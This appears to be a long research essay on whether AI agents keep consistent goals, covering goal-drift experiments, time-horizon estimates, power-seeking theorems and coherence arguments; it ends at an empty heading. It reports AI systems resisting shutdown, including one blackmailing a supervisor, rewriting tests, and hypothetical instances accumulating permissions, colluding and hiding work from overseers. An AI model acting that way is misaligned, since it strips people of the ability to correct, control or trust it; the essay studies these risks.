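
H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, an agent that is 99 percent accurate at each step has about a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show up in a test of short questions, but it makes the agent capable of tasks ten times as long.

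To test whether real models behave like this, the researchers gave them a list of words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns.

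The models made more mistakes as the task went on, perhaps because the longer prompt confused them or because they were responding to mistakes already in it. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the record of earlier turns. When the record contained only correct answers, very large models were almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, and making a model larger did not prevent this. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. Because these errors share a cause in the context, they do not cancel out.

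Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a record of only wrong answers as after a correct one, apparently because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the prompt also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent as reasoning gets longer, but here reasoning made models steadier, perhaps because the task had a simple method they could reapply each turn.

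The researchers also measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. The figure was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate was about one in every 10,000 steps.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a running total is a poor proxy for carrying out a real project. The score counts any mistake as a failure even if the model later corrects it, and real tasks often allow several routes to the same end. The task also puts no pressure on the model to pursue a different goal, as experiments on goal drift do.

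### Drift in a simulated fund

Arike and colleagues had language models manage the portfolio of a fictional firm called Apex Capital. They instructed each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the two goals required different stocks. Each simulated quarter, the agents received new prices and money to invest. They also received news articles and emails that favored the other goal, such as arguments that higher profits would help pension funds, but no message directly told them to change their goal.

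The researchers measured drift by comparing an agent's purchases under pressure with its purchases without pressure. If the share of its money that it put into stocks serving its goal fell from 80 percent without pressure to 60 percent with it, its drift was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other goal completely.

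Some of this drift may have been reasonable. If a fund manager is told to maximize profits and the fund's own stakeholders then keep complaining about pollution, the manager has reason to wonder what the firm really wants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable of the four models, drifted furthest from the profit goal under the simple instructions, with scores above 0.9. They also responded more strongly to the clearer instructions, as one would expect if they had been trying to work out what was wanted and the extra sentences told them.

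In a harder version, the agent had to maximize profits first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, and it stayed close to its goal even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Most agents drifted more by failing to sell their old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

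To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they instead kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be imitating whatever they had apparently done before. Most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant, but the conclusion agrees with what Sinha and colleagues found with running totals.

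### Taking over from a weaker agent

In March 2026, *Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading simulation with newer models and a different score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B

A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and B is the total budget. An agent with £80 of its £100 in the right stocks and £20 in the wrong ones scores 0.2. The score is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if all of it works against it. The score depends only on the current portfolio, so an agent that strays and then corrects itself can return to 0.

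Under pressure alone, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models hardly drifted over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had run for 30 quarters while drifting from its profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning usually drifted further in the same direction. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned the fund to its profit goal.

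In the goal-switching test, models had to cut emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then switch to profit, the reverse of the earlier test. The newer models consistently recognized when to switch, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then followed the new goal imperfectly. The test was harder when models took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had handled the first phase and the next ten quarters. After the 32-quarter phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within another ten quarters. The others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, although their instructions were to use the whole budget. The charity's assistant would be doing something similar if it stopped signing contracts for a canceled project but kept paying for the old ones.

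In the goal-reversal test, a model spent 15 quarters maximizing profits. The researchers then replaced the goal in its original instructions with minimizing emissions, without announcing the change, and let it continue for ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally switched when it could reason but not otherwise, and Qwen3-235B kept maximizing profits. Very few runs mixed the two goals.

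The models that failed this last test kept pursuing their earlier goal after their instructions changed. Continuing an existing record looks like weak commitment to a goal when the record shows drift, and like stubbornness when it shows 15 quarters of steady trading. Someone who saw only the last ten quarters of such a run, in which the agent competently pursued profit against its instructions, might conclude that it cared about profit. A simpler explanation is that the model was continuing its record, which an observer could test by giving the same model the new instructions in a fresh session.

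It is unclear why GPT-5.1 was the exception. It followed the operator in every run when the operator's instructions and a user's message gave contradictory goals, but obeying the operator does not explain much. GPT-5-mini did the same and still needed explicit instructions to keep fully to its goal, and Qwen3-235B, which came next on that test, was among the models most prone to drift. Results often varied widely between runs with the same model, and each trading experiment had only ten runs. In a second simulation, in which agents ranked emergency room patients, the effect of an inherited record depended strongly on the environment.

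### How long agents stay on task

An agent usually has to keep adjusting its actions towards one goal to finish a long project, so completion rates, which have risen quickly, are also evidence about persistence. The longest 50 percent horizon, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, was about an hour in March 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that summer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

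In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

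A horizon of a week refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that lost track of its aim halfway through would seldom finish such a task.

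The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

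The larger doubt is whether agents persist as well in ordinary work, where the goal is less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own update included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent with poor judgment may still be pursuing its goal. But if the trustees ask it to "keep the charity healthy", it must keep deciding what counts as progress, and it could spend all year on the wrong things.

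Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. *Inherited Goal Drift* cites it as evidence that models differ considerably in how well they follow a complex goal over a long time.

### An assigned goal and a goal of one's own

In the trading simulation and in METR's tests, the agent's goal came from its prompt, which remained available at every step, so the agent never had to supply the goal itself. An agent can be very good at pursuing a goal it is given and have no goal of its own. The charity's assistant may uphold the £50,000 limit all year, but if another charity installs the same model with a limit of £80,000, it will uphold that limit just as consistently. The models that changed course as soon as researchers edited their instructions behaved in this way.

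A goal of the model's own would show up across tasks. For example, an assistant might steer everyone it worked for towards the same supplier, whether it was writing a budget, planning a conference or answering a question about printers. It could have this goal even if it often got distracted within a task. Conversely, a model could finish a week-long programming project without wanting anything once the project was over. Persistence within a task and persistence across tasks are therefore weak evidence of each other.

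The trading experiments contain a hint of such preferences. Agents drifted further when pressured to lower emissions than when pressured to raise profits, which could mean that the models already cared more about emissions. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether this was the reason or whether the messages favoring lower emissions were more persuasive. They studied only goals given in prompts and recommend further work on goals that models acquire in training.

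A model reliably carries only its weights from one task to the next, so a goal of its own would have to come from training. Developers already try to give models a stable character through training, and their results show how far trained dispositions carry over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

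The direct training seems to have taught the model something like a memorized answer. The improvement from training on advice is harder to explain that way, because giving advice is a different activity from acting under temptation. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

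If a character that developers deliberately train carries over so unevenly, a goal that a model picks up by accident may be just as patchy. A coding agent that learned to rewrite the tests it was supposed to pass might not do anything similar when handling a charity's letters. However, developers may teach honesty with a limited set of examples, whereas a habit that earns reward in almost every training task, such as doing whatever raises the score, could spread further because the model practices it in many settings.

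To look for a goal across tasks, researchers would need many tasks that have only the model in common. They could record a thousand independent decisions in which the assistant chooses between the same two equally good suppliers for unrelated users, and count how often it picks each one. A 60 percent preference would be almost impossible to detect in a single transcript. Over a thousand decisions, it would produce about 600 choices for one supplier instead of the 500 expected by chance, a difference of more than six standard deviations. To distinguish a goal from a habit, the researchers could then make the favored supplier harder to reach and see whether the assistant found another way to send it business.

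## Instrumental convergence without a consistent goal

A model with no goal that persists across tasks could still do the same dangerous thing in all of them. Suppose a charity's AI assistant wants to buy a training course when it writes memos but wants to save the money when it answers chats. Access to the charity's bank account would help with both aims, and so would staying switched on. If the assistant seeks access in both settings, its behavior will look consistent even though its aims conflict.

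Some people who worry about AI risk think this makes the dispute about lasting goals less important. In a forum exchange on whether a model's goals carry over between contexts, one of them imagines a model that receives a different utility function every time someone starts it. Almost all of these functions would give it reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. It could work this out afresh in each session, with no memory of earlier ones, and the commenter concludes that the risk would be about the same as from a system with one lasting goal. The argument has four steps:

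1. Local goals: in each context, the system pursues some goal.
2. Common means: resources and continued operation help with most goals.
3. Recurrence: the system will therefore seek resources and continued operation in most contexts, even if its final goals never repeat.
4. Similar danger: a system that does this is about as dangerous as one that seeks the same things for the sake of a single goal.

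The commenter makes an exception for goals that directly conflict with these means, as a wish to be switched off would.

### Staying on with random goals

Suppose that in each context the assistant can either let the trustees shut it down or stay on and then buy the course, buy a laptop or save the money. If each of these four outcomes has a utility drawn at random from the same range, each is equally likely to have the highest utility, so staying on is best in three cases out of four.

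If we repeat this in 20 contexts with fresh draws each time, each outcome will be best in about five of them. Staying on will be best in about 15, and has a 99 percent chance of being best in more than half. An observer would find no favorite outcome but would notice that the assistant usually preferred to stay on.

This preference is much less effective if shutdown is permanent. Suppose the trustees offer to retire the assistant for good in each of the 20 contexts, and it accepts whenever retirement is best by its current goal. If it draws a new goal at random in each context, the chance that it never accepts is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. If it keeps one randomly drawn goal throughout, the chance is 75 percent. If staying on offered 999 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 98 percent with new goals and 99.9 percent with a single goal. Inconsistent goals therefore make a system easier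 to retire, but the difference nearly disappears when staying on offers enough options.

The result also depends on the open outcomes differing from one another. If the assistant always valued the course, the laptop and the savings equally, staying on would be best only half the time.

### The retargetability theorem

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Its first example is the video game character Pac-Man, who can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple, and four of them make a fruit the best outcome. If an assignment makes the ghost best, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple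 best.

The theorem concerns any decision procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function. The orbit of θ is the set of all versions of it that result from rearranging its values among the outcomes. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is retargetable from A to B, n times over, if n rearrangements each turn every θ that favors A into one that favors B. The new versions must be parameters that the procedure could really have, and no two of them may coincide. Within every orbit, it then follows that

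(number of θ favoring B) ≥ n × (number of θ favoring A)

The proof is a counting argument. Every version that favors A has n partners that favor B, and no two of these versions share a partner, so at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit favors B or is neutral. In the shutdown example, n is 3, because shutdown can swap its utility with any of the three open outcomes. If the utilities are 10, 6, 3 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown is best in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18.

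This result also holds if the assistant is not an optimizer. Suppose it picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 5. Two outcomes always qualify, the ones worth 10 and 6. Shutdown is one of them in 12 of the 24 assignments, and in those the assistant chooses it half the time. It never chooses shutdown in the other 12, so overall it shuts down a quarter of the time, as often as an optimizer would. The same is true of an agent that is only more likely to choose better outcomes, and even of one that always picks the worst. This is because any rule that depends only on the utilities chooses each of the four outcomes equally often over all 24 assignments, and three of the four require staying on.

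This matters for inconsistent systems because the parameter need not be a lasting goal. A language model receives new instructions in each session, and it is useful because its behavior changes with them. Most instructions might therefore lead it to keep its options open, although none of its goals outlasts the session. Turner and Tadepalli do not prove this for prompts, and it is unclear what it would mean to rearrange the values in a written instruction.

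They also suggest that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could have directed it elsewhere. If an algorithm that can explore three more rooms stays in the first room to collect a key, swapping the rewards for the key and a sword makes it leave to get the sword. If this holds generally, more capable systems could show stronger convergence even as their errors became less consistent, and the hot-mess thesis would be less reassuring.

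However, the theorem counts parameters and does not measure how likely training is to produce each one. It does not apply to a procedure that does the same thing whatever its parameter, and it favors survival only if the system chooses by outcomes. Suppose that four of the five opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge lead to death and only climbing down the ladder avoids it. If rewards are attached to the moves themselves, an agent that picks the move with the highest reward will choose a fatal one under most reward assignments. An assistant that reuses learned responses may be closer to this agent than to Pac-Man. It may write a cautious reply because cautious replies suit chats, without considering what the reply will lead to.

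### Systems without final goals

The local-goals premise is therefore not trivial. *Against Instrumental Convergence* argues that a mind picked at random from those that pass a test would most likely do only the minimum the test required, and that agents that do not maximize utility rarely show instrumental convergence. This is plausible if the test consists of short questions, but the minimum needed to pass a week-long programming project already includes finding ways around obstacles.

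Other critics doubt that "goal" is the right concept. They think animals and trained networks have values that particular situations activate, rather than fixed final goals. Standard accounts of instrumental convergence assume fixed final goals, so using convergence to defend the argument about risk would assume the coherence that these critics dispute. They accept that inconsistent systems may show some kind of convergence, but they expect it to look quite different.

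The retargetability theorem answers part of this objection, because it covers many agents that don't maximize anything. Another reply is that to finish a long task, a system has to behave as if it had a goal, even if its weights contain no lasting one. This reply supports convergence only while the task lasts.

An agent can pursue a goal competently without preferring to stay on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button postponed shutdown. The training encouraged the agents to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, but to have no preference between a short run and a long one. They came close to doing both perfectly. Thorstad objects that the method reduces performance, because an agent that could collect more coins in five moves than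 in two will still choose two moves half the time. The experiment shows that developers can weaken the link between pursuing a goal and staying on, at least in very simple agents, if they accept some loss of performance.

### Random goals and trained goals

An AI system's goals are not chosen at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. But he considers it a fair concern that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the other desires it could have.

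Thorstad makes this point against the counting arguments. He values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to these two acts would make robbery attractive, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of acts creates many more ways to rearrange his values in favor of crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

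Thorstad also shows that the counts depend on how we describe shutdown. His example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland offered nine ways of counting sheep, the charity's assistant would have nine outcomes there and three elsewhere. With random utilities, it would choose Dreamland three times out of four. Thorstad argues that this case is a problem for the counting argument whether or not the counts predict behavior. If they do, developers can make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. If they don't, because a sophisticated agent would see that nine ways of counting sheep are much the same, the original argument about shutdown fails too.

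The second answer seems right, but it still allows some convergence. The assistant's tasks concern courses, laptops and savings, so differences between those outcomes matter to its goals, unlike differences between flocks. Staying switched on is useful when it gives a system control over something its current goal is about. How often that happens depends on what the system's goals are usually about.

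Krakovna and Kramar tried to account for training in the theory. In their model, which Thorstad describes in his paper on shutdown, an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behavior in training. Most of those functions can favor avoiding shutdown in a new situation, because training did not limit what they reward there. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one, because models learn general features such as theft, and these carry over. He is right that assuming equal likelihood is too pessimistic, but the uneven results of alignment training suggest that what carries over is hard to predict.

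A further problem is that the shutdown example assumes a model's goal is drawn independently in each context. In practice, the model has the same weights and training history in every context, which may be why Trhlik and colleagues found that models' broad rankings of outcomes were so similar across contexts. If training has given a model a strong reason to accept shutdown, it will probably do so in most contexts. A learned aversion to shutdown will probably recur too, but because of that training and not because avoiding shutdown happens to serve different goals.

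Tarsney uses random goals to represent our ignorance, and says he has not argued that real systems' goals are close to random. He adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously. But the three-in-four figure in the shutdown example comes from the example's setup, so it is not an estimate of how any trained model will behave.

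### When power has a price

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars helpful, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If a superintelligence wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would delay the delivery. Gallow argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so expecting a superintelligence to acquire resources with few drawbacks assumes something about what it wants.

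Gallow then asks which choices random desires would favor. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. This is compatible with the shutdown example, where random desires favor staying on because it allows three later choices. In the online discussion of his paper, a reader objected that most random utility functions would make control over the future very valuable, so most agents would gain power early and use it later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what random desires would lead to in that case.

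Tarsney is more favorable to the common-means premise. If an agent that survives could always do nothing and get the same result as if it had died, surviving is never worse and often better. More generally, an agent that gains new options without losing any old ones can only benefit. He admits that real choices rarely add options without removing others. An assistant that resists shutdown, for example, may lose its users' trust and with it the chance to do what they ask.

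When each choice opens some options and closes others, there may be no fact about which gives more power. Tarsney proves this with a choice that is easy to work through for four outcomes. One action lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the best expected utility each action offers to two kinds of agent:

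| Agent's utilities | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose an agent can either rule out one outcome or make one outcome more likely. An agent that mainly wants to avoid a disaster should choose the first action, while an agent with a single ambition should choose the second. No ranking of the two actions by power could predict the choice without information about the agent's goals. A system whose goals shift might mainly want to avoid a disaster in one context and have a single ambition in another. It would then seek different kinds of power in the two contexts, and the recurrence premise would fail for choices like this one.

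Near-absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty will do well whatever its goal. Nearly every goal therefore favors gaining such power, unless doing so requires too great a sacrifice. For this reason, Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want. The same applies to inconsistent systems, provided that the agent that gains the power still has the same goal when it uses it.

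### When the goal will change

Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change. Without that assumption, agents have less reason to gather resources for later. Suppose the assistant currently wants to buy books for the charity. It can spend its money on 60 books now, or keep the money for a sale and buy 100. If it thinks it will still want books then with probability q, waiting is better only if q exceeds 0.6. If it also expects that it would sell 50 of the charity's existing books under a different goal, q must exceed 0.73. The assistant's reason to stay switched on weakens in the same way, because a future version with another goal may do nothing for the present goal, or may work against it.

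Two things limit this effect. It doesn't apply to goals that the assistant can achieve before the context changes, since the assistant needs the money and continued operation only until then. The assistant may also fail to foresee the change. If nothing in a memo session indicates that it will value things differently in chat sessions, it will save as though its goal were permanent, and the savings will be available in the next session.

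An assistant that does foresee the change has a reason to protect its present goal. It could sign a non-refundable contract for the training course before a chat session can cancel it. Bostrom included this kind of goal preservation in his original list of convergent means, and Gallow finds some support for it. Gallow also gives an exception, in which an agent's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right one changes her back. She has no reason to protect her goal, because the action that changes it is the one she wants to perform.

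In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality never requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish choosing suitable means to an end from choosing one's ends for good reasons, and instrumental convergence concerns only means. Suppose that on Tuesday the assistant drops its goal of buying the course. On Monday it had the goal and was doing what the goal required. On Wednesday it no longer has the goal, so it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

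One commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* considers this a debate over words. The commenter thinks the systems to fear are those that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. A system that chooses actions by predicting whether they will bring about an outcome will usually not choose to stop caring about that outcome, because doing so would make it less likely. This prediction doesn't depend on whether abandoning a goal is irrational. Developers need to know what systems will do, even if Southan and colleagues are right about what rationality requires.

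But a context-dependent system may never make such a decision. The assistant values the course less on Tuesday because the same weights respond differently when someone opens a chat window, not because it chose on Monday to change its values. Models' preference for protecting their goals also seems to vary with context, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings of AI self-modification did.

### What carries over between contexts

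The danger is similar to that from a single goal only if the gains accumulate. If the assistant persuades the treasurer to give it £500 of computing credit, but the credit expires when the session ends, the next session starts with nothing. Gains can carry over through the assistant's notes, money or access that persists, or other copies running at the same time.

Persistent access is the easiest of these to overlook because it requires no shared goal and no memory. Suppose that in one session an assistant asks for permission to read the bank statements so it can finish a budget. In another, it asks for permission to make payments so it can settle an invoice, and in a third, it asks staff to let it make payments without individual approval because the approvals slow it down. If nobody withdraws these permissions, the assistant has far more control at the end of the year than at the start,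 and it can use all of that control in later sessions.

Sohl-Dickstein expects the varied failures of different instances not to accumulate. This is reasonable for final goals but less so for means that serve many goals, such as permissions. Suppose 100 sessions each push the charity's choice of supplier one step in a random direction. The pushes mostly cancel, leaving a net change of about ten steps. But if 75 of the sessions each gain a permission and the other 25 each give one up, the assistant ends with 50 more than it started with. The trustees could prevent most of this buildup by having each permission expire when the task that needed it ends.

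Instances with different goals could also obstruct each other. Power is not always scarce. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza would each go along with any topping another suggested, so each has complete control over the order. But when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one can get its way only if the others cannot stop it. The memo instance that wants to buy the course then has reason to keep the chat instance away from the account. Their rivalry might help the trustees, for example if one instance reports another, but it might also do damage if both rush to spend the money first.

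The two instances could instead cooperate. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of gaining control of the budget by acting alone, but together they would certainly succeed. If they then tossed a coin for it, each would have a 50 percent chance. They would have to communicate, agree to gain control first and settle the budget's use later, and trust each other to honor the coin toss. Copies of a system with one lasting goal would not need such an agreement, which is an important reason to doubt that the danger is the same in both cases.

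### Shutdown experiments

In 2025, several experiments tested whether language models would resist shutdown. In one, which Thorstad recounts, Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

A larger study by Schlatter and colleagues used a less dramatic setting. Thirteen models solved a series of mathematics problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

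Instructions changed these rates a great deal. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the prompt added that the model should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over any other.

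These results seem to fit the reply about local goals. The models had a task from the prompt, shutdown would have interrupted it, and they avoided shutdown without needing any lasting goal. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to solve the problems and had not been told to stop, so a model trying to do what the user wanted might reasonably have carried on.

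Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this explanation on three leading models. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared when they added to the stronger instructions that the models could allow the shutdown by continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A system trying to protect itself should have resisted more after learning this. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain most of the resistance in this setting better than self-preservation does, although Grok 4's 67 percent is harder to explain that way because its instructions already covered the conflict with the task.

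Another participant in the forum exchange replied that if developers can set a model's goal in each context, they can also add a rule that takes priority over it, such as never doing anything its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood it. In these results, one added sentence was enough, or nearly enough, for GPT-5 and o3. Such a rule is less reassuring when the goal comes from training instead of the prompt. It also has to work in every context. A model that ignored the rule in 2 percent of a million sessions would ignore it 20,000 times, so context dependence can undermine a safety rule as well as a dangerous aim.

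A shutdown request can also give an agent information that changes what it has reason to do. Suppose an assistant values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 6. An urgent request then convinces it that continuing carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster worth −100. Staying on is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so it should shut down. Thorstad uses this kind of reasoning to argue that agents that prefer to keep running may still stop when someone asks. The argument works only if the assistant counts the disaster as bad, and a system with shifting values might do so in most contexts but not all.

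None of these experiments shows what a system would do if its own actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and Thorstad thinks most of their results for models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. The models also date from 2025 and had to avoid shutdown only briefly. A system that seeks resources over months would have to keep doing so through many changes of context.

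### Which forms of convergence survive

Inconsistency weakens instrumental convergence least within a single task. While the assistant is moving the charity to a new bank, it needs to keep running and keep its access, even though it would value a training course differently in a memo. This form of convergence requires only that the system choose actions for their outcomes and that no stronger instruction or value lead it to stop.

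A tendency to gain resources across many contexts can also survive without a consistent goal, but it depends on the system's surroundings as much as on the system. It is plausible where permissions and money carry over from one context to the next and nobody reviews them. Goal preservation is less likely to survive, because a system that moves between aims without deciding to will often have no occasion to defend any of them.

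The argument for catastrophe requires agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is the form of power-seeking that is hardest to get without a consistent goal. If a plan to do so took six months, sessions with unrelated goals would have to continue one another's work, hide it from the people checking their records and accept that the power might be used for some other goal. Needing the same means would give them some reason to do this, but much less than sharing a goal would. The commenter's claim that the risk is about the same is therefore too strong, unless one context lasts long enough for the whole plan or the system repairs its inconsistencies during it.

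## Pressures towards and against coherence

A system that resolved its own contradictions could turn a collection of passing aims into one lasting goal. The charity's assistant currently values a training course at £3,000 in memos and £1,200 in chats. Whether this contradiction persists depends largely on how much harm it causes and whether anyone able to remove it notices that harm.

### The coherence argument

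Many writers on AI risk expect capable systems to become coherent because others can exploit agents that are not. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out their argument in three steps:

1. Theorems show that unless an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to choose strategies that are worse than others by its own standards.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose such strategies.
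3. These systems will therefore act as if they maximize expected utility.

The usual example is an agent with circular preferences that pays for three trades and ends up with the apple it started with. Writers often add that a utility maximizer is likely to pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

Rohin Shah objects to this addition. Any behavior, even that of a creature that only twitches, fits some utility function, so we can't learn from the argument which outcomes an agent cares about. Shah accepts that the argument works if we assume the agent already cares about fairly simple things, such as money, but then the goals come from that assumption and not from the theorems.

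Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah's point concerns what is logically possible, while the risk depends on what is likely. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for access no better than the $5 membership gave. Although an observer could explain this as a preference for that exact series of purchases, if the assistant wants its user to have both a gym and money but weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money it values. The assistant and its developers then have a reason to change how it chooses.

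Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. The company would get further under any one of them. Shah has since agreed that weak goals could grow stronger this way. Neither of them knows how strong this pressure is, and Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make people coherent.

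She also gives an example of context-dependent preferences, in which an agent will pay $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. The agent faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because its preferences about Tuesday balls and other balls do not conflict. But if its owner would never pay $13 for one, the owner loses money every Tuesday and has a reason to change the agent. The charity's assistant may be similar. If it values the course differently in memos and chats, it might have no reason of its own to change, but the trustees would have a reason to change it.

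### Preferences with gaps

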